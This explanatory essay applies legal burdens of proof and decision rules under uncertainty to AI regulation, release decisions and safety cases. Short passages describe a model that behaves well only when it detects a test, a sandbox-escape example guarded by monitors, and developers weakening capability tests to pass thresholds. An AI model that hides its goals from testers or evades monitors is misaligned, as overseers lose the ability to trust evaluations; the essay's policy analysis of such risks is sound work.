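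Suppose a judge and a scientist each consider a claim 60% probable, and think accepting a false claim is as bad as rejecting a true one. The judge will rule for the claimant, while the scientist will probably gather more evidence. Both are reasonable, because the scientist has a third option, which is to wait. Say each error does 100 units of harm, and waiting until the truth is known does 10. Accepting the claim now would do 40 units of harm on average, and rejecting it would do 60, so she should wait. Waiting is the best choice at any probability between 10% and 90%. If waiting did more than 50 units of harm, she should never wait.

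Waiting usually harms the parties to a lawsuit. An injured claimant may need the money to live on, and a company cannot easily plan with a large claim outstanding. Often no better evidence will ever turn up, so the delay would cause this harm without any benefit.

Jeffrey's objection to accepting hypotheses is also much weaker in court. He worried that nobody can know how bad it would be to wrongly accept a hypothesis without knowing what people will use it for. A judge knows what her finding will be used for, because she makes it for one decision. It usually binds only the parties, and everyone else is free to disagree with it. A developer deciding whether to release a particular model is in roughly the same position, although the decision affects far more people.

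### The duty to decide

Instead of reaching a decision, a Roman judge could swear that the matter was not clear to him (*non liquet*) and withdraw from the case. The writer Aulus Gellius did this as a young judge in the second century. A man of excellent character claimed to have lent money to a man of terrible character, but had no documents or witnesses. Gellius could not bring himself to rule against the honest man, but did not think he could rule for him on character alone.

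Most modern legal systems do not let judges refuse to decide a case. Article 4 of the French Civil Code, which dates from 1804, allows a judge to be prosecuted for denying justice if they refuse to rule on the pretext that the law is silent, obscure or insufficient. The wording covers only gaps in the law, but French courts have also applied the article to judges who refused to rule because the parties had not supplied enough evidence. A judge who cannot tell what happened has to rule against the party with the burden of proof.

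The International Court of Justice may have made an exception in 1996. The United Nations General Assembly had asked it whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The Court answered that this would generally violate the law of armed conflict. But given the state of the law and the facts available to it, the Court could not conclude definitively whether a state might lawfully use them in an extreme case of self-defence, when its survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this answer, and the president's casting vote decided the matter.

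Lawyers still dispute whether this was a non liquet and whether the Court was entitled to give one. Judge Rosalyn Higgins wrote in her dissent that non liquet had no place in the Court's case law. Judge Vladlen Vereshchetin defended the answer because the Court was giving an advisory opinion, and he thought an adviser who finds a gap in the law should report it rather than try to fill it. The distinction is sensible, since an adviser can admit to being undecided if someone else will decide. It is less reassuring here because the states that wanted to know whether their nuclear deterrents were lawful had no higher court to ask.

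### What courts do with suggestive science

Judges have to decide cases, but they often need help from scientists, who are used to leaving questions open. The US Supreme Court considered how judges should handle scientific testimony in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two children with birth defects had sued the maker of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Many courts at the time admitted scientific testimony only if it rested on methods that scientists in the field generally accepted. The Supreme Court replaced this rule for federal courts, requiring trial judges to make sure that scientific testimony was relevant and reliable. Judges could ask, for instance, whether the theory could be tested, whether other scientists had reviewed it, and how often the method gave wrong results.

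The Court admitted that judges would sometimes keep a genuine discovery from a jury. It accepted this because courtrooms and laboratories have different aims. Scientists can consider many hypotheses that turn out to be wrong, because they can keep revising their conclusions. A court has to settle a dispute quickly and finally, and a wrong hypothesis may cause one party to lose the case.

The Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a handbook for American judges, likewise warns them not to look for scientific precision, because a courtroom is not a laboratory. It says the law should reflect an understanding of the science, and should neither free companies to cause serious harm nor force them to give up useful substances unnecessarily.

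When the Bendectin case returned to the lower court, the judges wanted evidence that the drug more than doubled the risk of birth defects. That threshold follows from the balance of probabilities. If a drug multiplies a risk by R, it causes R − 1 more cases for every case that would have happened anyway. The probability that it caused any given user's case is therefore (R − 1)/R, which is above 0.5 only if R is above 2. A drug that raised the risk by 50% would cause a third of the cases among its users, which would give a regulator good reason to worry, but no user could win in court with that figure alone.

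A claimant can also lose before a jury hears her evidence. Robert Joiner was an electrician in Georgia who often had to put his hands and arms into the fluid that cooled electrical transformers. Some of it turned out to contain PCBs, toxic chemicals that Congress had largely banned in 1978. He developed lung cancer in 1991 and sued the manufacturers, arguing that PCBs and related chemicals had promoted the disease. He had also smoked for about eight years. The U.S. Supreme Court's *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997) describes the studies behind his experts' opinions:

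- Infant mice had developed cancer after researchers injected massive doses of PCBs into them. It was a different type of cancer from Joiner's, and he was an adult whose exposure had been far lower.
- Former workers at an Italian plant that used PCBs had died of lung cancer more often than expected, but the researchers saw no grounds for blaming their exposure.
- Workers at a factory that made PCBs had also died of lung cancer somewhat more often than expected. The increase was not statistically significant, and the researchers did not suggest a link.
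- Norwegian cable workers exposed to mineral oil had a significant increase in lung cancer deaths, but the study did not mention PCBs.
- A group of people in Japan exposed to PCBs had a significant increase too, but they had also swallowed toxic rice oil.

The trial judge excluded the experts' testimony, and Joiner lost without a jury trial. An appeals court reversed the exclusion, but the U.S. Supreme Court reinstated it. The Court accepted that experts often extrapolate from data, but judges do not have to admit an opinion when only the expert's word connects it to the data. A judge may find "too great an analytical gap between the data and opinion proffered", as quoted in the Environmental Law Reporter's *General Elec. Co. v. Joiner*. An AI evaluator leaves a similar gap by inferring from a model's high score on a written biology test that novices could use the model to make a virus.

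Some of the reasoning in *Joiner* is open to criticism. An increase that is not statistically significant is still weak evidence of harm, and several weak studies can support a conclusion that none of them supports alone. The Court held that the trial judge could find the studies insufficient even in combination. In a partial dissent (reprinted by FindLaw), Justice John Paul Stevens was not prepared to say whether this was fair to the experts, because they had relied on the work of at least thirteen researchers and the court record contained only one of the studies. Justice Stephen Breyer agreed with the majority and argued that, because fear of lawsuits can drive a product off the market, judges have to help ensure that this happens to harmful products and not safe ones.

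None of these judges ruled out that PCBs cause lung cancer. The Supreme Court asked only whether the trial judge had abused discretion by excluding the experts' testimony, so it might also have upheld a judge who let the jury hear them. It left open whether other chemicals in the fluid had contributed to Joiner's cancer. Another electrician could have sued the next year with better studies and won. The ruling was also consistent with the ban on PCBs, because Congress had been concerned with the danger to people in general, while Joiner had to show what had caused his own cancer. Likewise, an AI developer that wins a lawsuit because the claimant's experts could not prove causation should not claim that a court found its model safe.

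### Acting before the trial

A final judgment can take years, and the harm may happen in the meantime. Courts can therefore grant interim relief, a temporary order that applies until the trial. An interim injunction, for example, forbids one party from doing something until the court decides whether it has the right to do so. The judge has to decide whether to grant this relief before hearing all the evidence.

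Judge Richard Posner put the choice into a formula in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), a dispute between a maker of surgical staplers and its distributor. The judge should grant the injunction if

P × harm to the claimant from refusal > (1 − P) × harm to the defendant from granting it

where P is the probability that the claimant will win at trial. This is the error-cost threshold again, with a wrongly granted injunction as the false alarm and a wrongly refused one as the missed hazard. P is not simply the probability of danger, however, because the claimant may be right about the facts and still lose on the law.

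Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to read scans, and the vendor is about to replace it with a new version. The hospital believes the new version misses tumours and the contract forbids the change, so it asks a court for an injunction to stop the replacement until the trial. The judge gives the hospital a 30% chance of winning. If she wrongly refuses the injunction, she expects harm to the hospital and its patients equivalent to $2 million. If she wrongly grants it, the vendor will lose $500,000. Refusing has an expected cost of 0.3 × $2 million, or $600,000, and granting has an expected cost of 0.7 × $500,000, or $350,000. She should therefore grant the injunction, and with these amounts at stake she should do so whenever the hospital's chance of winning is above 20%.

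The figures are much less certain than they look. Judge Luther Swygert, who dissented in the 1986 case, thought that judges should weigh these questions flexibly, not by formula. Posner himself presented the formula as a summary of the factors that judges already weighed. Courts usually count only irreparable harm in the calculation, meaning harm that a later payment could not make good. They also often require the claimant to post a bond or promise compensation in case the injunction turns out to be a mistake.

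Some courts would refuse an injunction to a claimant with a 30% chance of winning. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the US Supreme Court required claimants to show that they are likely to succeed at trial and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction. In England, since *American Cyanamid v. Ethicon* (1975), a claimant has usually needed to show only that there is a serious question to be tried, after which the judge compares the harm on each side. The English rule is closer to Posner's formula, because a large enough harm can make up for a fairly weak case.

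Even if the court grants an interim injunction, the hospital will still have to prove its case at trial on the balance of probabilities. If its case is still only 30% probable on the evidence by then, it will lose, and the vendor can install the new version.

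## Who bears the burden of proof

Whoever assigns the burden of proof settles in advance every case in which the evidence runs out.

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two different duties. The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence for a claim to be worth considering. Robert Joiner failed to meet it because, once the judge had excluded his experts, he had too little evidence to reach a jury. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if all the evidence is in and the judge is still unconvinced.

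The burden of producing evidence and the burden of persuasion can fall on different parties. In American employment law, a worker who says she was fired because of her race first has to show facts that suggest it. Her employer must then produce evidence of another reason, such as poor work, but doesn't have to persuade the court that this was the real reason. If the employer produces that evidence, the worker still has to persuade the court that the real reason was race. Similarly, a law can require AI developers to test their models and publish the results, yet leave the government to prove that a model is dangerous.

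### One trial, two results

The trial of AI help for laboratory novices shows what reversing the burden of persuasion does. Its confidence interval for the effect of AI help ran from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points. Suppose a legislature sets the harm limit at 5 points.

The interval extends both above and below the harm limit of +5, so the same results lead to different decisions depending on who has the burden of proof. If the regulator has to prove that the effect exceeds the limit, the models stay on sale, because the whole interval would have to lie above +5. If the developer has to prove that the effect is below the limit, the models stay off the market, because the whole interval would have to lie below +5. The burden matters only when the evidence is too weak for either side to prove its case. With a harm limit of 10 points, the developer would win under either rule, because the whole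 interval lies below 10.

How often the burden of proof decides the outcome depends on the standard of proof. Suppose whoever bears the burden must show that their claim is at least 75% probable. A regulator who has to prove danger can then restrict a model only if the probability of danger is at least 75%, while a developer who has to prove safety can sell it only if that probability is 25% or less. If the probability is between 25% and 75%, the outcome depends on who bears the burden. If the standard is instead the balance of probabilities, the burden matters only in the rare case of an exact tie. By the error-cost formula, a regulator should use a 75% threshold for restricting a model if a false alarm is three times as bad as a missed hazard, and a 25% threshold if a missed hazard is three times as bad as a false alarm. Assigning the burden is therefore a judgement about which error is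 worse, even if the legislature never discusses it in those terms.

### Medicines and chemicals

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States first tests it in the laboratory and on animals. It sends the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with a plan for human trials, which may begin unless the agency objects within 30 days. The trials usually grow from a few dozen people to hundreds or thousands. The company then applies for approval. By law, the FDA must refuse if the tests show that the drug is unsafe or "do not show" that it is safe. Since 1962, it has also had to refuse if the company lacks substantial evidence that the drug works.

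Before 1962, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying to the FDA unless the agency objected. In 1960, Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She had no proof that it was dangerous, but she kept rejecting the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. The company was still waiting in late 1961, when doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects.

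The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which covers industrial chemicals, worked almost in reverse. Chemicals already in use stayed on the market. To restrict one, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to find that it presented an unreasonable risk and then choose the least burdensome measure that would give adequate protection. To order tests, the EPA first had to find that the chemical might present such a risk, or that large amounts of it reached people or the environment, so for many chemicals it needed some evidence of danger before it could require testing. A company with a new chemical had to give 90 days' notice but did not have to run any particular tests, and it could begin production if the EPA did nothing.

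The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Chemical Regulation* (2005) that only about 15% of the notices for new chemicals included health or safety test data. The EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals in use when it began its reviews in 1979, and it had banned or limited only five chemicals or groups of chemicals. It spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, but an appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991, partly because the agency had not shown that milder measures would be inadequate.

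Congress amended the Act in 2016. A company can no longer start making a new chemical just because 90 days have passed; the EPA must first reach a finding on it. If the EPA has too little information to judge the risk, it must issue an order that restricts the chemical or forbids it until the company supplies more. The EPA can also order tests more easily, and it no longer has to choose the least burdensome measure. But it still has to find an unreasonable risk before it can restrict a chemical already on the market.

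Under the "no data, no market" rule in REACH, the European Union's chemicals law, a company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it and submit data on its properties and uses. Larger amounts require more data. This is mainly a burden of production. Registration does not mean that anyone has found the substance safe, and authorities that want a general restriction still have to show an unacceptable risk. For listed substances of very high concern, such as some that cause cancer, the company also bears the burden of persuasion. It may use them only if it shows that it adequately controls the risk, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

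### Why a firm may prefer not to know

A burden on the regulator can make ignorance profitable. Suppose a product will earn $100 million, and a test that costs $2 million has a 10% chance of finding a hazard that would end sales. Without the test, the regulator has no way to discover the hazard. The firm's expected earnings are then as follows:

| | Firm does not test | Firm tests |
|---|---|---|
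| Regulator must prove danger | $100 million | $88 million |
| Firm must prove safety | $0 | $88 million |

Testing costs the firm $12 million on average under the first rule and earns it $88 million under the second. The 1976 Act strengthened the incentive not to test by requiring firms to report evidence of substantial risk, which a firm that never tested was less likely to have.

Lawsuits, however, give the firm a reason to test. If it expected an undiscovered hazard to cost it more than $120 million in damages, it would test under either rule. But victims have to trace their injuries to the product, which is hard when nobody has studied it.

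A firm that has to prove safety is tempted to choose tests it will pass. An AI developer that must show a model is below a capability threshold can benefit from testing it with a poor scaffold and too few attempts, because both can make the model look less capable. The regulator therefore has to specify the tests or check how hard the developer tried to bring out the model's capabilities.

### Should developers carry it?

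People who want AI developers to bear the burden of proof often point out that developers hold the information. METR, for example, had to rely on benchmark scores from OpenAI when it could not trust its own measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a good argument for giving developers a burden of production, which is a duty to hand over evidence, but it does not settle who should lose if the evidence is still inconclusive after everyone has seen it.

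Cost is another reason to place the burden on the developer. A developer already has the model, the computers and staff who know how to get the best out of the model, so it can run most tests more cheaply than anyone else. Governments may have the advantage in a few fields, such as nuclear weapons, where the relevant knowledge is secret.

Developers also profit from their models, and it seems fair that whoever gains from a risk should pay to have it checked. But they could pay without running the tests themselves, and their profit is, if anything, a reason to distrust tests they run alone. Drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews since 1992, and AI developers could fund a public laboratory in the same way.

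Only the argument from unequal errors bears directly on the burden of persuasion. If a model might help someone kill thousands of people, and holding it back for three months would only inconvenience its users, the developer should lose when the evidence is inconclusive. But delay could easily be the worse mistake for a model that helps hospitals catch infections early and has no obvious use as a weapon. The argument therefore supports placing the burden on developers for particular dangers, not for AI in general.

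Developers can rightly object that nobody can prove the absence of all danger, but no drug regulator requires such proof. If a legislature sets a harm limit and a level of confidence, a developer can often meet them, for instance with 3,000 clean runs for an upper bound of one in a thousand. The objection is much stronger for hidden goals. If a model may behave well whenever it detects a test, no number of clean runs is enough, and requiring proof amounts to a ban until someone invents a better method. A legislature that wants such a ban should say so and defend it.

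The burden of proof can also protect established companies from competition. A $5 million testing programme is trivial for the largest AI companies but could ruin a start-up. Exempting small firms helps, although a small firm can still build a dangerous model. The 1976 Act protected old products as well as old companies, because new chemicals had to go through a review that had not been required for the more toxic ones they might have replaced.

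Delaying a product until it is proven safe can also do harm. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 drug law had more than halved the number of new medicines reaching Americans each year. His critics answered that the decline had begun earlier and had other causes. Even if they are right, regulators have a reason to be too cautious, because patients harmed by an approved drug can complain, but those who die because a drug wasn't approved rarely know that it could have saved them. Deadlines and early access for a limited group reduce this harm without shifting the burden of proof. OpenAI could, for example, give a restricted cyber model to people who repair security flaws.

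### The burden in current AI rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers a burden of production but almost no burden of persuasion. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It does not have to convince any official that the model is safe, so it may release the model even if the evidence is inconclusive, as long as it reports honestly and follows its framework.

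That proviso can matter a great deal, because a developer that has promised to hold back a model unless it can rule out a danger, as Anthropic has done for some capabilities, has taken on the burden of proof itself. If it breaks the promise while the framework is in force, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the developer can rewrite the promise, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Having a framework also doesn't mean that the risk is low. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample text for a hypothetical developer, draws on SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, but METR warns that it does not believe the sample reduces risks to acceptable levels.

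New York came closer to a different rule. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state would have had to prove in court that the risk was unreasonable. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed the prohibition and brought the Act close to California's law. When the Act takes effect in January 2027, it will require developers to publish their frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but it will not stop them from releasing a model when the evidence is inconclusive.

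Officials usually cannot shift the burden of proof themselves when the law does not shift it. In 2023, a US appeals court held that a fisheries agency could not give endangered right whales the benefit of the doubt when the statute had not told it to.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest in placing the burden of proof on developers. It is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must define in advance which systemic risks (roughly, large-scale harms from the most capable models) they will accept. They must also leave a safety margin for the limits of their tests, later improvements in the model and the chance that safeguards will fail. They may develop, sell or use a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the evidence is too inconclusive to determine this, they must hold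 the model back, restrict it or add safeguards, and then assess it again.

This places the burden of persuasion on the developer, but the developer is also the first to judge whether it has met that burden. The European Commission can examine the reasoning afterwards. Under the AI Act, however, the Commission can impose mitigation measures only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", so part of the burden moves back to the regulator. A developer that sells worldwide may find it simplest to apply the stricter rule everywhere. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already covers its duties under both SB 53 and the AI Act.

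### DeepSeek's condition for public downloads

Some developers have put a burden on themselves beyond what American law requires. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its models, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the company's filters, and DeepSeek cannot recall the copies. In December 2026, it published a policy that sets conditions for such releases (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026).

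DeepSeek compares each model with existing ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Cheng (2026) describes the three tiers in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. An L1 model poses less risk than the strongest open-weight model in DeepSeek's reference set, and DeepSeek may release it. An L2 model matches or exceeds that reference model but stays below the frontier, and it needs further risk analysis, stricter safeguards and the approval of an internal ethics committee. An L3 model has reached the frontier in that area, and DeepSeek may publish its weights only if the company's analysis finds a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and its red lines, the risks it refuses to accept.

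The weights of an L3 model therefore stay private when the evidence is inconclusive. That fits the argument from unequal errors, because DeepSeek can still publish the weights later, whereas publication is irreversible. DeepSeek also tests models without the filters it runs on its own service, since people who download the weights won't have those filters.

Under these tiers, however, a DeepSeek model could drop from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer if a competitor releases the weights of a more dangerous model. DeepSeek could fairly answer that this one release would then add little to the existing danger, but if every company reasons this way, each can follow the others in releasing more dangerous models.

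DeepSeek also judges its own proof, through an ethics committee of at least seven members drawn from management and from teams such as safety, legal and product. The company promises to publish a summary of test results and its reasons for each release, but it records the safety margin internally. Cheng notes that how to quantify this margin is still an open problem. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, Liu (2026) doubts whether companies will keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests.

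### OpenAI's proposal and the safety case

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

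Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power, where Britain formally introduced them in 1965. They start with a main claim, which the developer divides into smaller claims until it can support each with an argument and evidence. Suppose a developer claims that a model will not do serious damage from inside its sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, during training. It might argue that the sandbox blocks every route to the internet, that monitors would notice an attempt to escape, and that staff would stop the run in time. If it has never measured how quickly staff respond at night, the claim about staff is unsupported. A reviewer can then reject the whole case, and the run does not continue, even if there is no evidence that the model would try to escape.

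A safety case puts two burdens on the developer, who has to produce the document and then persuade someone with it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu describes how OpenAI's reviews would work. A member of another team writes a dissent report on flaws in the case for a training run, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run even if the others are convinced. Training also pauses automatically if staff do not acknowledge a priority alert in time.

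The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model advances to each new stage. By December, its leaders were proposing that all developers show they have adequate safeguards before their models pass agreed capability limits. They left open who would enforce this, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

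In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the September proposal would be a very large improvement if OpenAI fully implemented it, but he isn't sure it would be enough. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation.

Some safety engineers doubt that AI developers are using safety cases properly. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that much of the work on AI safety cases tries to justify a system only after developers have built it. Engineers judge the safety of an aircraft engine by the decisions made throughout its design as well as by its tests, and they keep revising the safety case until the engine leaves service. AI developers who base a safety case on a failure to find problems just before release are treating an inconclusive test as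 proof. Their case can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that approves a decision someone has already made. OpenAI's proposal partly meets this objection because it starts during training. But Feakins and colleagues also object to separate cases for separate stages, since decisions at one stage affect the risks at the next.

A sound safety case can still fail if the person who signs it does not understand it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that a good safety case once showed that its authors understood the system, but no longer does when people work in a hurry and AI can generate coherent text. They propose that decision-makers make a separate case for their own understanding. A manager would have to show that she can explain the safety argument, reason with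 it, predict what would happen if conditions changed, challenge it and revise it. She would also list what she does not understand and say whether it matters.

Barrett and colleagues applied the method to a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, and found that using it changed the safety argument itself. They have not yet tried their tests of understanding on real decision-makers. The idea still suits OpenAI's veto well, because a chief scientist who cannot follow a safety case has not been persuaded by it, and that is reason enough to stop the run under a burden of persuasion.

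## Choosing when probabilities are unknown

A burden of proof can settle a dispute between two sides, but many decisions involve more than two options. A developer that cannot show its model is safe could hold it back, release it with filters and monitoring, or spend another three months testing it. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing among such options when nobody can justify a single probability of danger. The rules often lead to different choices, and each depends on an assumption that its user should be ready to defend.

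### An invented release decision

The figures in this example are invented. A developer has tested a model and still does not know whether it has a dangerous capability. Its experts' estimates of the probability range from 0.5% to 30%, and each expert has a reasonable argument. The table gives the value of each possible result to everyone affected, in arbitrary units.

| Option | Capability absent | Capability present |
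|---|---|---|
| Release | +100 | −1000 |
| Release with safeguards | +80 | −100 |
| Hold back | −20 | −20 |

If the model is harmless, the safeguards cause a loss of 20 units by getting in the way of honest users. If it is dangerous, they prevent most of the harm. Withholding the model causes a loss of 20 units in both cases because people go without a useful product.

The standard rule is to maximise expected utility. The developer multiplies the value of each result by its probability, adds up the products for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. If p is the probability that the capability is present, the totals are:

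- release: 100(1 − p) − 1000p = 100 − 1100p
- release with safeguards: 80(1 − p) − 100p = 80 − 180p
- hold back: −20

Plain release has the highest total if p is below about 2.2%, safeguarded release if p is between about 2.2% and about 56%, and holding back if p is higher. The experts' estimates lie on both sides of 2.2%, so the developer cannot use the rule to decide whether to add safeguards. At 0.5%, plain release is worth 94.5 units and safeguarded release 79.1. At 30%, plain release is worth −230 and safeguarded release 26.

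Many statisticians would tell the developer to choose a single probability anyway. In 1954, Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices satisfy certain consistency conditions acts as if she had exact probabilities and maximised expected utility. The developer could take the midpoint of the range, about 15%, and use safeguards. But a colleague who gives nine-tenths of the weight to 0.5% and one-tenth to 5% gets an average of 0.95%, and she would release the model without safeguards. A single set of weights is also hard to defend if no single probability can be defended.

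### Ellsberg's urn

Many people deliberately break Savage's conditions, even though the conditions look harmless. The best-known example comes from Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather win $100 if a red ball is drawn than if a black one is. They would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

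No probabilities fit both preferences. Preferring red to black makes sense only if red is more probable than black. Yellow wins in both the "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" bets, so preferring "black or yellow" makes sense only if black is more probable than red. People are choosing the bets with known odds, which are one in three for red and two in three for "black or yellow".

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, called this behaviour deliberate and orderly. He thought people who make these choices act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest, though they do not expect the worst. When he tried his examples on leading economists and statisticians, some kept to Savage's conditions and others cheerfully broke them. Savage himself broke them and stuck to his choices after thinking them over.

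Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Harvard, replied with an argument about a coin toss. Suppose heads gives you the bet on red and tails gives you the bet on "black or yellow". Whatever colour is drawn, you have an even chance of $100. Now suppose heads gives you the bet on black and tails gives you the bet on "red or yellow", the two bets that most people like less. Your chance is again even, whatever the colour. Anyone who prefers both of the first bets ought to prefer the first coin toss, yet the two tosses offer the same chance of winning. Ellsberg answered that the coin changes the problem. It does remove the ignorance that put people off, but Raiffa's argument still shows that avoiding unknown odds can lead to inconsistency.

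### Four rules for the same decision

Four well-known rules do not require a single probability. Applied to the invented example, they give these results:

| Rule | How to score an option | Release | Safeguards | Hold back | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Its worst result | −1000 | −100 | −20 | Hold back |
| Hurwicz's rule | a × best result + (1 − a) × worst result, with a = 0.5 | −450 | −10 | −20 | Safeguards |
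| Minimax regret | Its largest regret (lowest wins) | 980 | 80 | 120 | Safeguards |
| Maxmin expected utility | Its lowest expected value for any p in the range | −230 | 26 | −20 | Safeguards |

Under maximin, the developer picks the option with the least bad worst result, which amounts to treating the worst as certain. The developer would hold the model back even if the experts put the danger at one in a trillion, or if releasing it with safeguards would bring a million units of benefit should it prove harmless. It is hard to call that prudent. Maximin also depends heavily on which outcomes people remember to list. Suppose a rival might release an equally dangerous model, and holding back would then leave defenders without a tool they need, a loss of 120 units. If the loss from safeguarded release is still at most 100, the developer would now release with safeguards. A developer that wants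 to release can therefore look for one more way holding back might go badly.

Leonid Hurwicz's rule is less pessimistic because it averages the best and worst results, with more weight on the best result the more optimistic the decision-maker is. With a weight of 0.5 on the best result, safeguards narrowly beat holding back. Holding back wins if that weight is below about 0.44, and plain release wins only if it is above about 0.98. In this example, the weight functions exactly like a probability that the model is harmless. A developer that chooses 0.5 "because we don't know" is therefore acting as if the danger were 50% probable, which is more than any of its experts believes.

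Regret is the gap between what an option yields and what the best option would have yielded in the same circumstances. If the model is harmless, plain release is best, and the regret is 20 units for safeguarded release and 120 for holding back. If the model is dangerous, holding back is best, and the regret is 80 for safeguarded release and 980 for plain release. The developer picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. This rule gives a missed benefit the same weight as a harm of the same size, which many people would reject if the harm is a death and the benefit is a more convenient product.

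Under minimax regret, adding an option that the developer would not choose can change which of the other options it should choose. Suppose the developer could also lend the model to a government laboratory that builds defences against the suspected capability. This is worth +40 if the capability exists and −50 if it doesn't. Lending the model has a largest regret of 150, so the developer will not do it. But it raises the best available result if the model is dangerous from −20 to +40, which raises the largest regret for safeguards from 80 to 140. The largest regret for holding back stays at 120, so the developer should now hold the model back.

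Leaving out an option can matter even more. If nobody thinks of the safeguards, all four rules favour holding back. With a single probability and no safeguards option, expected utility favours plain release up to about 11%, although safeguards would have been better from 2.2%. Looking for a better option may well be more useful than arguing about the rule.

### Using the range

Maximin, Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret all ignore the experts' range of 0.5% to 30%. Maxmin expected utility uses it. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave the rule its standard form in 1989. The decision-maker starts with a set C of probability distributions, calculates each option's expected utility under every distribution in C, and judges the option by the lowest figure:

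V(option) = minimum, over all P in C, of the expected utility of the option under P

The rule accounts for the usual choices in Ellsberg's example. The bet on black has a worst-case chance of zero, because there might be no black balls, while the bet on red has a one in three chance. "Black or yellow" has a guaranteed two in three chance, while "red or yellow" might have only one in three.

In the release decision, both kinds of release have their lowest figures at 30%, the top of the range, so no other probability in the range affects the choice. If the top were 2%, the developer should release the model without safeguards, and if it were 60%, the developer should hold the model back. Whoever decides which experts count therefore greatly influences the result. An opponent could block the release by finding one credible expert who puts the danger above 56%, even if twenty others put it below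 1%.

Ellsberg's own rule gives less weight to the worst case. The decision-maker takes a weighted average of an option's value at her best estimate and its lowest value over the range, and the weight on the best estimate expresses her confidence in it. Suppose the developer's best estimate is 1%, which makes plain release worth 89 units and safeguarded release 78.2. Plain release has a much lower worst-case value, so the developer should still use safeguards unless its confidence in the 1% estimate is above about 96%.

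### What a test is worth

So far the developer has had to choose with the evidence it already has. If it can test further, it should ask how much knowing the result would improve its choice.

A perfect test for the capability would let the developer release a harmless model and hold back a dangerous one. If p is 30%, the average outcome with the test is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−20), or 64 units. Without the test, the best choice is safeguarded release, which averages 26 units, so the test is worth 38. If p is 0.5%, the averages with and without the test are 99.4 and 94.5, so the test is worth only about 5 units.

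Waiting for the test is justified only if the loss from the delay is smaller than the value of the test. If the loss is below 5 units, the developer should wait whichever expert is right. If it is above 38, no estimate in the range justifies waiting. Between those figures, the decision depends on p, so the developer has to decide which estimates to rely on. But this is often a smaller problem than the original one, because people who disagree widely about the danger may still agree that a two-week delay would do little harm.

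Real tests are worth less than perfect ones. Suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If p is 30%, the developer should hold back a flagged model and release an unflagged one with safeguards. That raises the average result from 26 to 38.2, so this test is worth about 12 units, compared with 38 for a perfect test. A test would be worth nothing if its result could not change the developer's choice.

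The same calculation shows another weakness of maximin. After a perfect test, the worst outcome is that the model turns out to be dangerous and the developer holds it back, at −20. Holding it back without a test also gives −20. A developer following maximin would therefore give up no payoff for a perfect test, even though the test might show that the model is safe to release.

### Keeping options open

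Waiting is worth more if one of the options is irreversible, as publishing a model's weights is.

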